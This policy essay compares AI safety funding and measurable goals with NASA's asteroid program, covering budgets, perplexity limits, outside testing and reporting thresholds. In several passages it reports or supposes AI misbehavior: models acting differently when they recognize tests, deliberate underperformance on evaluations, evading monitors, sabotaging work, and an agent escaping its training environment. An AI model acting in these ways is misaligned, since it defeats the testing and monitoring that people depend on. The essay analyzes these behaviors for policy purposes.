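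Advocates have asked for bigger sums before. In a January 2025 memo, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to give NIST an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing that year. Congress passed a full-year stopgap funding bill instead. NIST's AI budget for 2025 was $51 million, and it committed only $38.2 million of that before the year ended. Starting in July 2024, NIST also received $10 million from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to build tools for evaluating AI. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* reports that NIST has committed about $6.2 million of it.

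### Money from Britain, philanthropy and companies

Congress provides only part of the funding for AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million (then about $125 million). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research in early 2025. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

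| Funding | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor, 2026 | $300 million | One year of building a telescope |
| NASA's asteroid surveys and related work, 2025 | $41 million | One year of searching, tracking and research |
| NIST's AI work, 2026 | At least $55 million | One year of research, standards and testing, including CAISI |
| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | One year of testing and standards |
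| CAISI, 2027 request | $27 million | The same work, with 34 more positions |
| CAISI, House bill | $20 million a year | Permission to spend, but no money |
| British taskforce, 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for more than one year |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Grants from one call for proposals |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of its computing power at the time | A four-year pledge, not a budget |

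These figures can't be meaningfully added together. The British and philanthropic figures are commitments from particular years rather than current annual budgets, and OpenAI's pledge has no stated monetary value. Some money would also be counted twice, because the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that the British institute announced in 2025, combines government money with contributions from companies and foundations.

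Company spending is especially hard to classify, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. NASA's asteroid survey budget doesn't have this problem, because there is no commercial market for the results.

### Paying for research and restraining companies

AI safety includes research on dangerous systems and rules for the companies that build them. The research can cost as little as an asteroid survey. CAISI's $27 million would be more than planetary defense received in any year before 2014, and less than a tenth of NEO Surveyor's budget for 2026. Hardly anyone in Congress would have to give anything up to fund it.

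Restraining companies can cost them a great deal, even though the government spends little to do it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could not offer them again for 19 days, until July 1. The order needed almost no federal funding, so comparing federal budgets would miss nearly all of its cost.

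OpenAI's positions in 2024 show how much this difference matters. In August it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and would have let the state sue them. The governor vetoed the bill in September. In October OpenAI joined dozens of companies and other organizations in asking Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. The institute, CAISI's predecessor, was a federal testing body that published voluntary guidance.

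Current federal policy leans toward industry self-regulation. President Trump backed that approach at a meeting with technology executives in September 2026 and promised to keep America's lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). In Congress, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill that would write CAISI into law and add safety provisions for the most advanced models. It would also override many state AI laws. AI safety supporters could gain a better-funded testing office from the bill but lose state rules that would have bound the companies.

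Planetary defense is a precedent for only part of AI safety, because NASA never had to tell a profitable industry to slow down. A cheap research program would directly address the main danger if that danger is that nobody understands how advanced models behave. But if companies would release models even after good tests had shown them to be dangerous, more money for testing won't be enough, and the asteroid program offers little guidance on how to stop them.

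### Jones's estimate and Chevalier's reply

Even a very expensive AI safety program could be worth its cost, given the possible loss. The economist Charles Jones made this case in the 2025 paper that prompted Chevalier's asteroid calculation. He noted that in 2020 the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In most of the cases Jones modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce that risk was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, or 30,000 times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026.

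A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why the answer is so large:

1. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is 3.4 million expected deaths.
2. At $7.5 million per life, the benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones, preventing them is worth $25.5 trillion.
3. Spread over ten years, this comes to about $2.6 trillion a year, or roughly 8% of GDP.

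This is the most Americans should pay to remove the risk completely. Spending that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much, so the right budget depends on how much risk the money can remove. A small program would need to remove very little to be worth funding. CAISI's requested $27 million would be worth spending if it prevented four expected deaths, which would require lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 94 million.

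That result doesn't help Congress decide whether to fund CAISI, a university laboratory or a treaty negotiation, because almost any plausible program would pass and nobody can measure a reduction of 1 in 94 million from any of them.

Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that governments will. Part of the doubt is about using the usual value of a statistical life, which is estimated from dangers such as car accidents, where the people who pay for safety get most of the benefit. The same was largely true of COVID-19, since people who stayed home protected themselves and governments could vaccinate their own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, much of the benefit of American spending would go to foreigners, so past spending to save American lives may not show how much Americans would pay to reduce that risk.

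Chevalier's other objections are political. Voters already struggle to judge spending on asteroids, and with AI even the probability is a matter of opinion. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth and correct it within days, while expert estimates of the chance of extinction from AI vary widely. According to Chevalier, some are as low as the chance of a civilization-ending asteroid impact, 1 in 700,000 a year. Using that figure in the calculation above reduces the justified spending from $2.6 trillion a year to about $3.6 billion.

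Even $3.6 billion is more than 100 times CAISI's requested budget. So if a larger testing program could remove even 1% of the risk, the disagreement among experts doesn't weaken the case for it very much. The disagreement matters far more for costly restraints, which might be worthwhile if the risk is 1% but absurd if it is 1 in 700,000 a year. A company that opposed such restraints could easily find an expert with a low estimate.

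Countries may also leave the spending to one another. Most already do this with asteroids, but the United States has gone ahead anyway, because its telescopes are just as useful when other countries don't contribute. AI safety research is similar, at least when researchers publish it. Slowing AI development is harder because other countries could profit from not slowing down, whereas no country profits from a greater asteroid threat. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its own AI development, others might take more risks to capture the economic benefits, which could cancel the gain in safety.

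The remaining difference is that governments can't buy a remedy for AI risk equivalent to asteroid deflection. Chevalier expects that a space agency with several years' warning might eventually be able to deflect an asteroid with near certainty. The lack of such a remedy for AI weakens the case for committing 1% of GDP right away, but it strengthens the case for research to find one. NASA's asteroid program also had no tested remedy for its first two decades, though everyone at least agreed that the goal was to make an asteroid miss.

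Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that the president and Congress were maintaining planetary defense in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. This was too pessimistic about NIST, at least. Congress raised the agency's AI budget from $51 million to $56 million, and the White House then asked for $73 million.

### Researchers who work for the companies

Planetary defense depended on a small group of scientists who could tell Congress that NASA was neglecting a danger. Some of them relied on NASA grants, so they were not completely independent, but none of their employers made money from asteroids. Many leading AI safety researchers work for the companies whose products they study. They often need to, because the companies have the most advanced models and the computing power to experiment on them.

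In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

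The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

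The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them for good reasons. But the case would be a problem for AI safety's constituency on either account, because it gives colleagues who might want to testify before Congress a reason to be careful. If OpenAI is right, researchers can lose their jobs over what they share with an outside evaluator, even when safety has nothing to do with the decision. If the researchers are right, the company punished them for doing safety work.

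Working inside a company has advantages too. A safety researcher there can delay or change a model before release, which few outside critics can do. Companies can also lobby effectively for safety work that benefits them, as the Applied Physics Laboratory did for DART. AI companies might press for federal testing that reassured their customers, but they would have less reason to press for tests that could keep a product off the market.

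An independent constituency would need people outside the companies able to do serious work. CAISI plans to hire AI scientists and engineers for about $144,000 to $169,000 a year, far less than the leading companies pay. The House bill would also cap how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap.

Universities may offer a better route. Obernolte warned that advanced AI research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, because nobody else can afford the computing power. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software, and the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for his bill to make it permanent. Congress provided $30 million for the resource's pilot program in 2026, about three times CAISI's allowance. The resource isn't a safety program, but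 it could support AI safety experts in many states, as NASA's grants to observatories did for planetary defense. Those experts could study the danger without working for a company that creates it.

Planetary defense could also draw on the public's affection for space. During the fight over NASA's 2026 budget, supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, and more than 300 people attended two days of lobbying, according to Kiraly. They were defending missions to Jupiter and Pluto as well as the asteroid work. AI safety would have trouble drawing support from enthusiasm for AI, because many AI enthusiasts worry that safety rules will slow it down.

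### National security, cybersecurity and standards as hosts

Dreier argues that asteroid work got money when it served other NASA goals, which suggests that AI safety should look for a host program. CAISI already has several possible ones. In its request, NIST justifies the $16 million increase mainly by what it would do for American industry and security. It says the increase would speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Preventing severe harm is part of the security case, because CAISI would test for national security threats, including AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons.

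National security is the most powerful of these hosts. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal that same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. Supporters of AI safety had sought for years to have the government test models before release, and national security officials obtained something close to that within months.

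The same host makes the work hard to check. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the system worked. Anyone can look up how many asteroids NASA has found, but if the government tests AI models in secret, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good, and safety advocates can't use the results to ask for more money.

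Cybersecurity may be a better fit. Banks, hospitals and government agencies already need protection from hackers, so demand for the work doesn't depend on beliefs about future AI. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program received $88 million in 2026, well above the agency's AI budget. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems is useful for guarding against both criminals who use the model and a model that acts against its developer's wishes. CAISI plans to hire two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. But a model that hides its mistakes from its supervisors could be seriously dangerous without unusual hacking ability, and a cybersecurity program would have less reason to look for that behavior.

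A technical standards agency is the most natural place for CAISI, but it gives CAISI the least power. NIST has worked with companies on measurement for more than a century, and they trust it partly because it doesn't regulate them. Its AI guidelines are voluntary. NIST is also vulnerable at the moment because the White House wants to cut the rest of its research.

All three hosts could redirect the work. The asteroid search was mildly redirected when it had to find a small target for astronauts, but this did little harm because the same telescopes find asteroids of every size. AI tests are more specific, so a test designed to show that a Chinese model is less capable or less secure than an American one won't show whether the American one is safe.

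CAISI's recent history gives some reason for concern. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation", and the House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. After an executive order on September 29, 2026, required agencies to use the term "super intelligence", NIST's *Super intelligence* began calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI's budget matters more than its name, but the budget request also describes new priorities. About $5 million of the $16 million increase would go to research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". CAISI would also examine advanced Chinese models, as it did in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4. The request does not mention the danger that people could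 lose control of an AI system.

Some of the original safety work continues under the new labels. NIST's recent publications include guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, a central concern for people worried about losing control of AI. Evaluators who learn to measure one model's abilities can apply much of what they learn to another. NASA's program kept a legal mandate to find 140-meter asteroids even while it helped look for smaller ones. CAISI has no comparable mandate yet, so a new administration could change which questions it studies by changing the budget request.

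### What AI safety has that asteroid science lacked

AI safety also has advantages that the asteroid searchers lacked. A huge industry depends on public trust in AI, governments are spending heavily on the technology, and AI incidents are far more common than asteroid scares. People also don't laugh at AI safety the way they laughed at asteroids in the early 1990s. In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion to expand the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Diverting 1% of that to safety research would provide $50 million, five times CAISI's 2026 allowance.

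The early record supports this optimism. The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2024. The Trump administration later removed "safety" from its name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but within about two years of its opening the administration was asking Congress to more than double its budget. If Congress agrees, CAISI's funding in its fourth year will reach a level that the asteroid program took 16 years to pass.

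However, more money in the industry may not lead to more for independent safety work. Congress may decide that rich companies should pay for their own safety research, which would leave the companies in charge of it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can also spend far more on opposing a rule than CAISI spends on testing.

Incidents don't reliably bring research money. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out much of a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations. An event like that strengthens the case for cybersecurity spending more than the case for research on controlling advanced AI. Asteroid scares usually produced new mandates without new funding, and AI incidents could do the same. They could also lead the government to act directly against a company, as it did in June 2026. If incidents are frequent,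 the public might get used to hacking and fraud with AI and stop treating each new case as a warning.

The asteroid program had a National Research Council study of what three different budgets would buy, an advantage that a larger industry can't supply. Obernolte proposed a fivefold increase, from $20 million to $100 million, which was as large as the increases between those budgets, but he had no such study. He told the committee that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

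## Whether AI safety could set equally concrete goals

NASA's advisers could work out what three budgets would achieve because Congress's 140-meter goal had already defined when the job would be complete. No law does this for AI safety, so Obernolte had no such target to price. AI companies and governments proposed several goals in late 2026, but the most prominent ones lack a number, a deadline or independent verification.

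### What made the asteroid goals work

The asteroid goals had five advantages:

1. A countable population. Astronomers can estimate how many near-Earth objects they have missed.
2. A target that doesn't react to being measured. An asteroid keeps the same orbit whether or not anyone is watching it.
3. An agreed measure. Astronomers agree that an asteroid's size matters most.
4. Outside checking. Observatories share their data, so a team in another country can recalculate an orbit.
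5. Progress that lasts. A well-measured orbit stays useful for decades, and each year's discoveries add to the catalog.

Nobody knows how many dangerous behaviors released AI models have, but testers could estimate the number the way astronomers estimate how many asteroids they have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 dangerous behaviors in a model, another team working separately finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. If all the behaviors are equally easy to find, the model has about 100 of them (40 × 50 ÷ 20), and the teams have found 70. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Astronomers correct for the same problem with a model of asteroid orbits, but AI testers have no comparable model of how AI systems fail.

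AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer versions of Anthropic's Claude more often wrote that they were being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks, except when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 0.4%. If the next version recognized 95% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.1%, even though the model would still misbehave in 2% of real tasks.

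If a company's sales or legal duties depend on a safety score, its engineers will try to raise the score, and they may be able to do so without making the model safer. NASA also wanted to raise its asteroid count, but it could do so only by finding more asteroids.

Measures of AI quickly become outdated. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was a standard way to compare models for several years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A legal goal set in MMLU points in 2020 would have been useless within five years, while the 140-meter goal still means what it did in 2005.

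Outside checking depends mostly on access, which companies control. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". But the accord provides for external audits as well as internal ones, and the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding audits would bring AI closer to the asteroid case if the auditors could publish their findings.

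Planetary defense's hardest advantage to copy is that its progress lasts. An asteroid that astronomers cleared in 2010 usually needs only an occasional check, but a finding about one AI model may not hold for the next, which has different training and new abilities. New models are also arriving faster than testers can study the old ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Testing methods and software carry over from one model to the next, but a certificate that one model is safe doesn't cover its successor.

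### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

OpenAI made the most ambitious attempt at a shared number. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI developers use such measurements to set common limits. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles behind the plan. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one.

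The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text:

1. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word.
2. The developer takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculates its negative logarithm. The result is zero if the model was certain and correct, and it grows as the probability falls.
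3. The average over the whole passage is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity.
4. Reversing the logarithm gives the perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model was as uncertain on average as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" when loss (lower is better) falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He also proposes that developers stop at a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

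Perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling as early as a multiple-choice test does, and it reflects improvements in efficiency that a count of computing power would miss. It may also be harder for a model to distort, because developers measure it before they train the model to behave in particular ways. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it "a natural metric to track".

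Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. The table shows the OpenAI models Kaplan used as evidence, with figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

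| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most.

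Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer facing a limit on loss would want a worse result, which is easier to fake than a better one, just as a student can fail a good exam on purpose more easily than cheat to get a high score. Kaplan argues that changes to training could worsen the loss without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The last objection is that limiting pretraining to slow AI down could make AI less safe, because it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practice, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

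Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would have to obey any common limit, so it has an interest in finding fault with this one. A limit on loss per token would also restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.69, while one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss of 0.50. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this. But developers also use different test passages, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

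OpenAI's own data support Kaplan's main objection, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* praised the handling of asteroids, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on only a small amount of text.

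The larger difference is that an asteroid's size is a good guide to the damage it could do, whereas nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss. Even if every developer measured loss the same way, they would have little basis for setting the limit at 0.70 rather than 0.65.

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the results. This would cover far more of what matters, but each addition has a weakness. A developer could make a finished model score badly on purpose, and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring works only if the model tries its hardest.

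Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't set a first limit, say who would check compliance or include a penalty. The missing penalty may matter least, since the 140-meter goal had no penalty either, and NASA's critics still found it useful. But without a limit or someone to check compliance, nobody can show that a company has broken its promise.

Anthropic has made a narrower promise that people could check. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. An auditor with access to the company's records could verify both, but neither number measures how much safer the models became during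 the wait.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", ways to shut systems down, and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

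"Where appropriate" makes the promise on testing nearly impossible to break, because a company that allowed no outside tests could say that none were appropriate. A version modeled on the 140-meter goal might read: "By the end of 2028, outside testers will have had at least 30 days to examine 90% of new frontier models before release." If companies gave testers that access to only 60% of the models, everyone could see that they had missed the goal.

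The vagueness probably made the Paris Call easier to sign. Congress could set a target for NASA without NASA's agreement, while the French government needed the consent of competing companies and of countries with different laws. Even with the vague wording, the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The call's text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), argues that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, but the signers can manage less together without the two leading AI powers.

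A vague first step can still lead to concrete goals. One of the asteroid workshops that Congress ordered in 1990 produced a detailed search plan, which gave later advocates a minimum asteroid size, a percentage to find and a timetable. The Paris Call will be more useful if its signers produce a similarly detailed plan.

### Outside tests before release

The closest equivalent to survey completeness is the share of frontier models that an outside body tests before release. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute or an independent organization such as METR could do the testing and calculate the share each year.

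Both numbers need firm definitions. Without a rule for what counts as a frontier model, a company could call its new system a minor update. The goal should also set a minimum length and level of access for a test, so that an afternoon of testing a public version doesn't count. The numbers would also be small. If companies released 12 frontier models in a year, a 90% goal would allow them to skip only one. Even if the government kept the results secret, testers could publish the list of models and dates. Outsiders could then check the share of models tested, but not the quality of the tests.

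The largest gap is in the models that companies use but don't release, because testers could examine 100% of released models and still miss the most capable one. Anthropic's December data include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

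Counting models from when a company first uses them internally would close much of this gap, but testers would need to be inside the company to know when that was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists evaluators "with employee-like access" among Amodei's principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing.

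Even then, the goal would measure how many tests were done rather than how many models were safe. A model that failed every test would count the same as one that passed, unless the law also specified what happens after a failure.

### Yearly progress reports

Congress could require AI developers to report on safety every year, as it requires NASA to report on the 140-meter survey. Such reports are easy to require, and it is easy to check whether they were filed, but companies could fill them with good news unless the law specified their contents. Useful items might include the number of serious incidents, the share of training runs monitored, and how long known flaws went unfixed. Congress could make false statements an offense, but an agency with its own auditors would still have to compare the reports with company records to find them.

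Many companies already have material for such reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes frameworks in which developers set thresholds in advance for capabilities that would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical skills make a biological weapon. Companies could report each year which thresholds their models had crossed. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so a report that no thresholds were crossed could mean different things at different companies.

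Incident counts are also misleading when companies review different shares of their models' work. Suppose one company reviews 90% of its models' work and finds 45 serious incidents, while another reviews 10% and finds 10. The second company found fewer incidents but probably had more, since its rate implies about 100 in total, compared with 50 at the first. Each company would therefore need to report what share of the work it reviewed.

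Unlike NASA's reports, AI reports would have no natural end, and their measures would sometimes need replacing. When a company replaces a measure, it should report both the old and new ones for a year or two so that readers can tell progress from a change of definition. No report would cover dangers that the company hadn't thought to look for.

### A threshold for notifying governments

NASA must notify officials when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth exceeds 1%. An equivalent rule for AI would set a reporting threshold, and auditors would count how many times developers crossed it and how long they took to report each crossing.

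Computing power is the simplest threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order told developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies that rent out computers could help check how much computing power a developer used. But computing power is becoming a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, many used far fewer. Biden's rule would not have covered these models even if it had still been in force.

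A threshold based on capability would last longer but take more work to check. In one method described by the Frontier Model Forum, beginners attempt simulated versions of the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The government could, for example, require notice if the model doubled the success rate. An outside team would need to run the trial, since a developer could choose weak participants or an easy comparison.

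Governments could also require companies to report particular events. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. An escape like this is a clear trigger for a report because officials don't have to agree on how capable the model is, but the report would come only after the dangerous behavior had happened.

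All these thresholds would leave out dangers just below the line, and a notice doesn't settle how the government should respond. The asteroid rule has the same limits. Its advantage is that astronomers in several countries calculate the odds from shared data, so no one can delay the warning by keeping quiet. An AI developer may be the only one who knows that it has crossed a threshold, and an upcoming product launch may give it a reason to delay reporting it.

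### A public demonstration of a safeguard

DART gave planetary defense a result that anyone could understand. An AI developer could attempt something similar by publishing a pass mark for a safeguard, then letting outsiders try to defeat it in public. The safeguard might be a monitor that watches for an AI agent trying to sabotage its work. The outside team would make the agent attempt sabotage many times and count how often the monitor missed it.

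The more attempts the test included, the more its result would show. If the monitor caught all 300 attempts, observers could be fairly confident that it missed fewer than 1% of attempts like those, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. If the test had just 30 attempts and the monitor caught them all, observers could be fairly confident only that it missed fewer than about 10%.

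The demonstration would only cover attempts like those the outside team made. The team might not think of the methods a more capable model would use, and a model that recognized the demonstration might perform below its ability. DART had a similar limit, but physicists can calculate how much less a heavier asteroid would move. Developers have no such calculation for extending a result from one AI model to the next, so they would have to repeat the demonstration for each new model, more like a car crash test than a historic space mission.

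That may be an advantage. Planetary defense's single success brought it attention but no second deflection test, while requiring a test for every model would give outside laboratories steady work. The test could also be the milestone missing from OpenAI's proposal. Developers could agree not to pass a given limit until their monitoring system had survived an attack by people who didn't work for them.

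### Whether countable goals crowd out harder problems

Measurable goals can draw effort away from problems that are harder to measure. The central question for many AI safety researchers is whether a very capable model has the aims its developers intended, and no one can yet express the answer as a percentage. If Congress paid for tests and reports, ambitious researchers might work on those instead. Kaplan expressed a similar worry about reinforcement learning, that limiting one kind of training would shift effort to another.

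Planetary defense gives this objection some support. NASA spent heavily on a telescope that served a numerical goal but gave little help to its small staff and old cameras.

One reply is that a vague goal doesn't protect the work. The goals in NASA's planetary defense plan were so vague that auditors could hold the agency to almost nothing. Supporters of hard research could instead ask for countable resources, such as a minimum amount of computing time for university researchers each year. They would need an outside checker for that too, since OpenAI's pledge of computing power included a figure and still went mostly unfulfilled.

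Countable work can also help with the harder problems. Testers who learn to catch a model hiding its abilities will probably understand more about how models deceive people, but only if they have time to study a surprising result before moving on to the next model.

The objection is more serious for AI than for asteroids. The largest asteroids carried most of the danger, so NASA could start by counting only those, but no one knows whether outside testing of AI systems before release would address 80% of the danger from AI or 5%. Until researchers can estimate that share, Congress would be wise to write an expiry date into any AI safety goal, so it has to decide every few years whether it is still counting the right thing.
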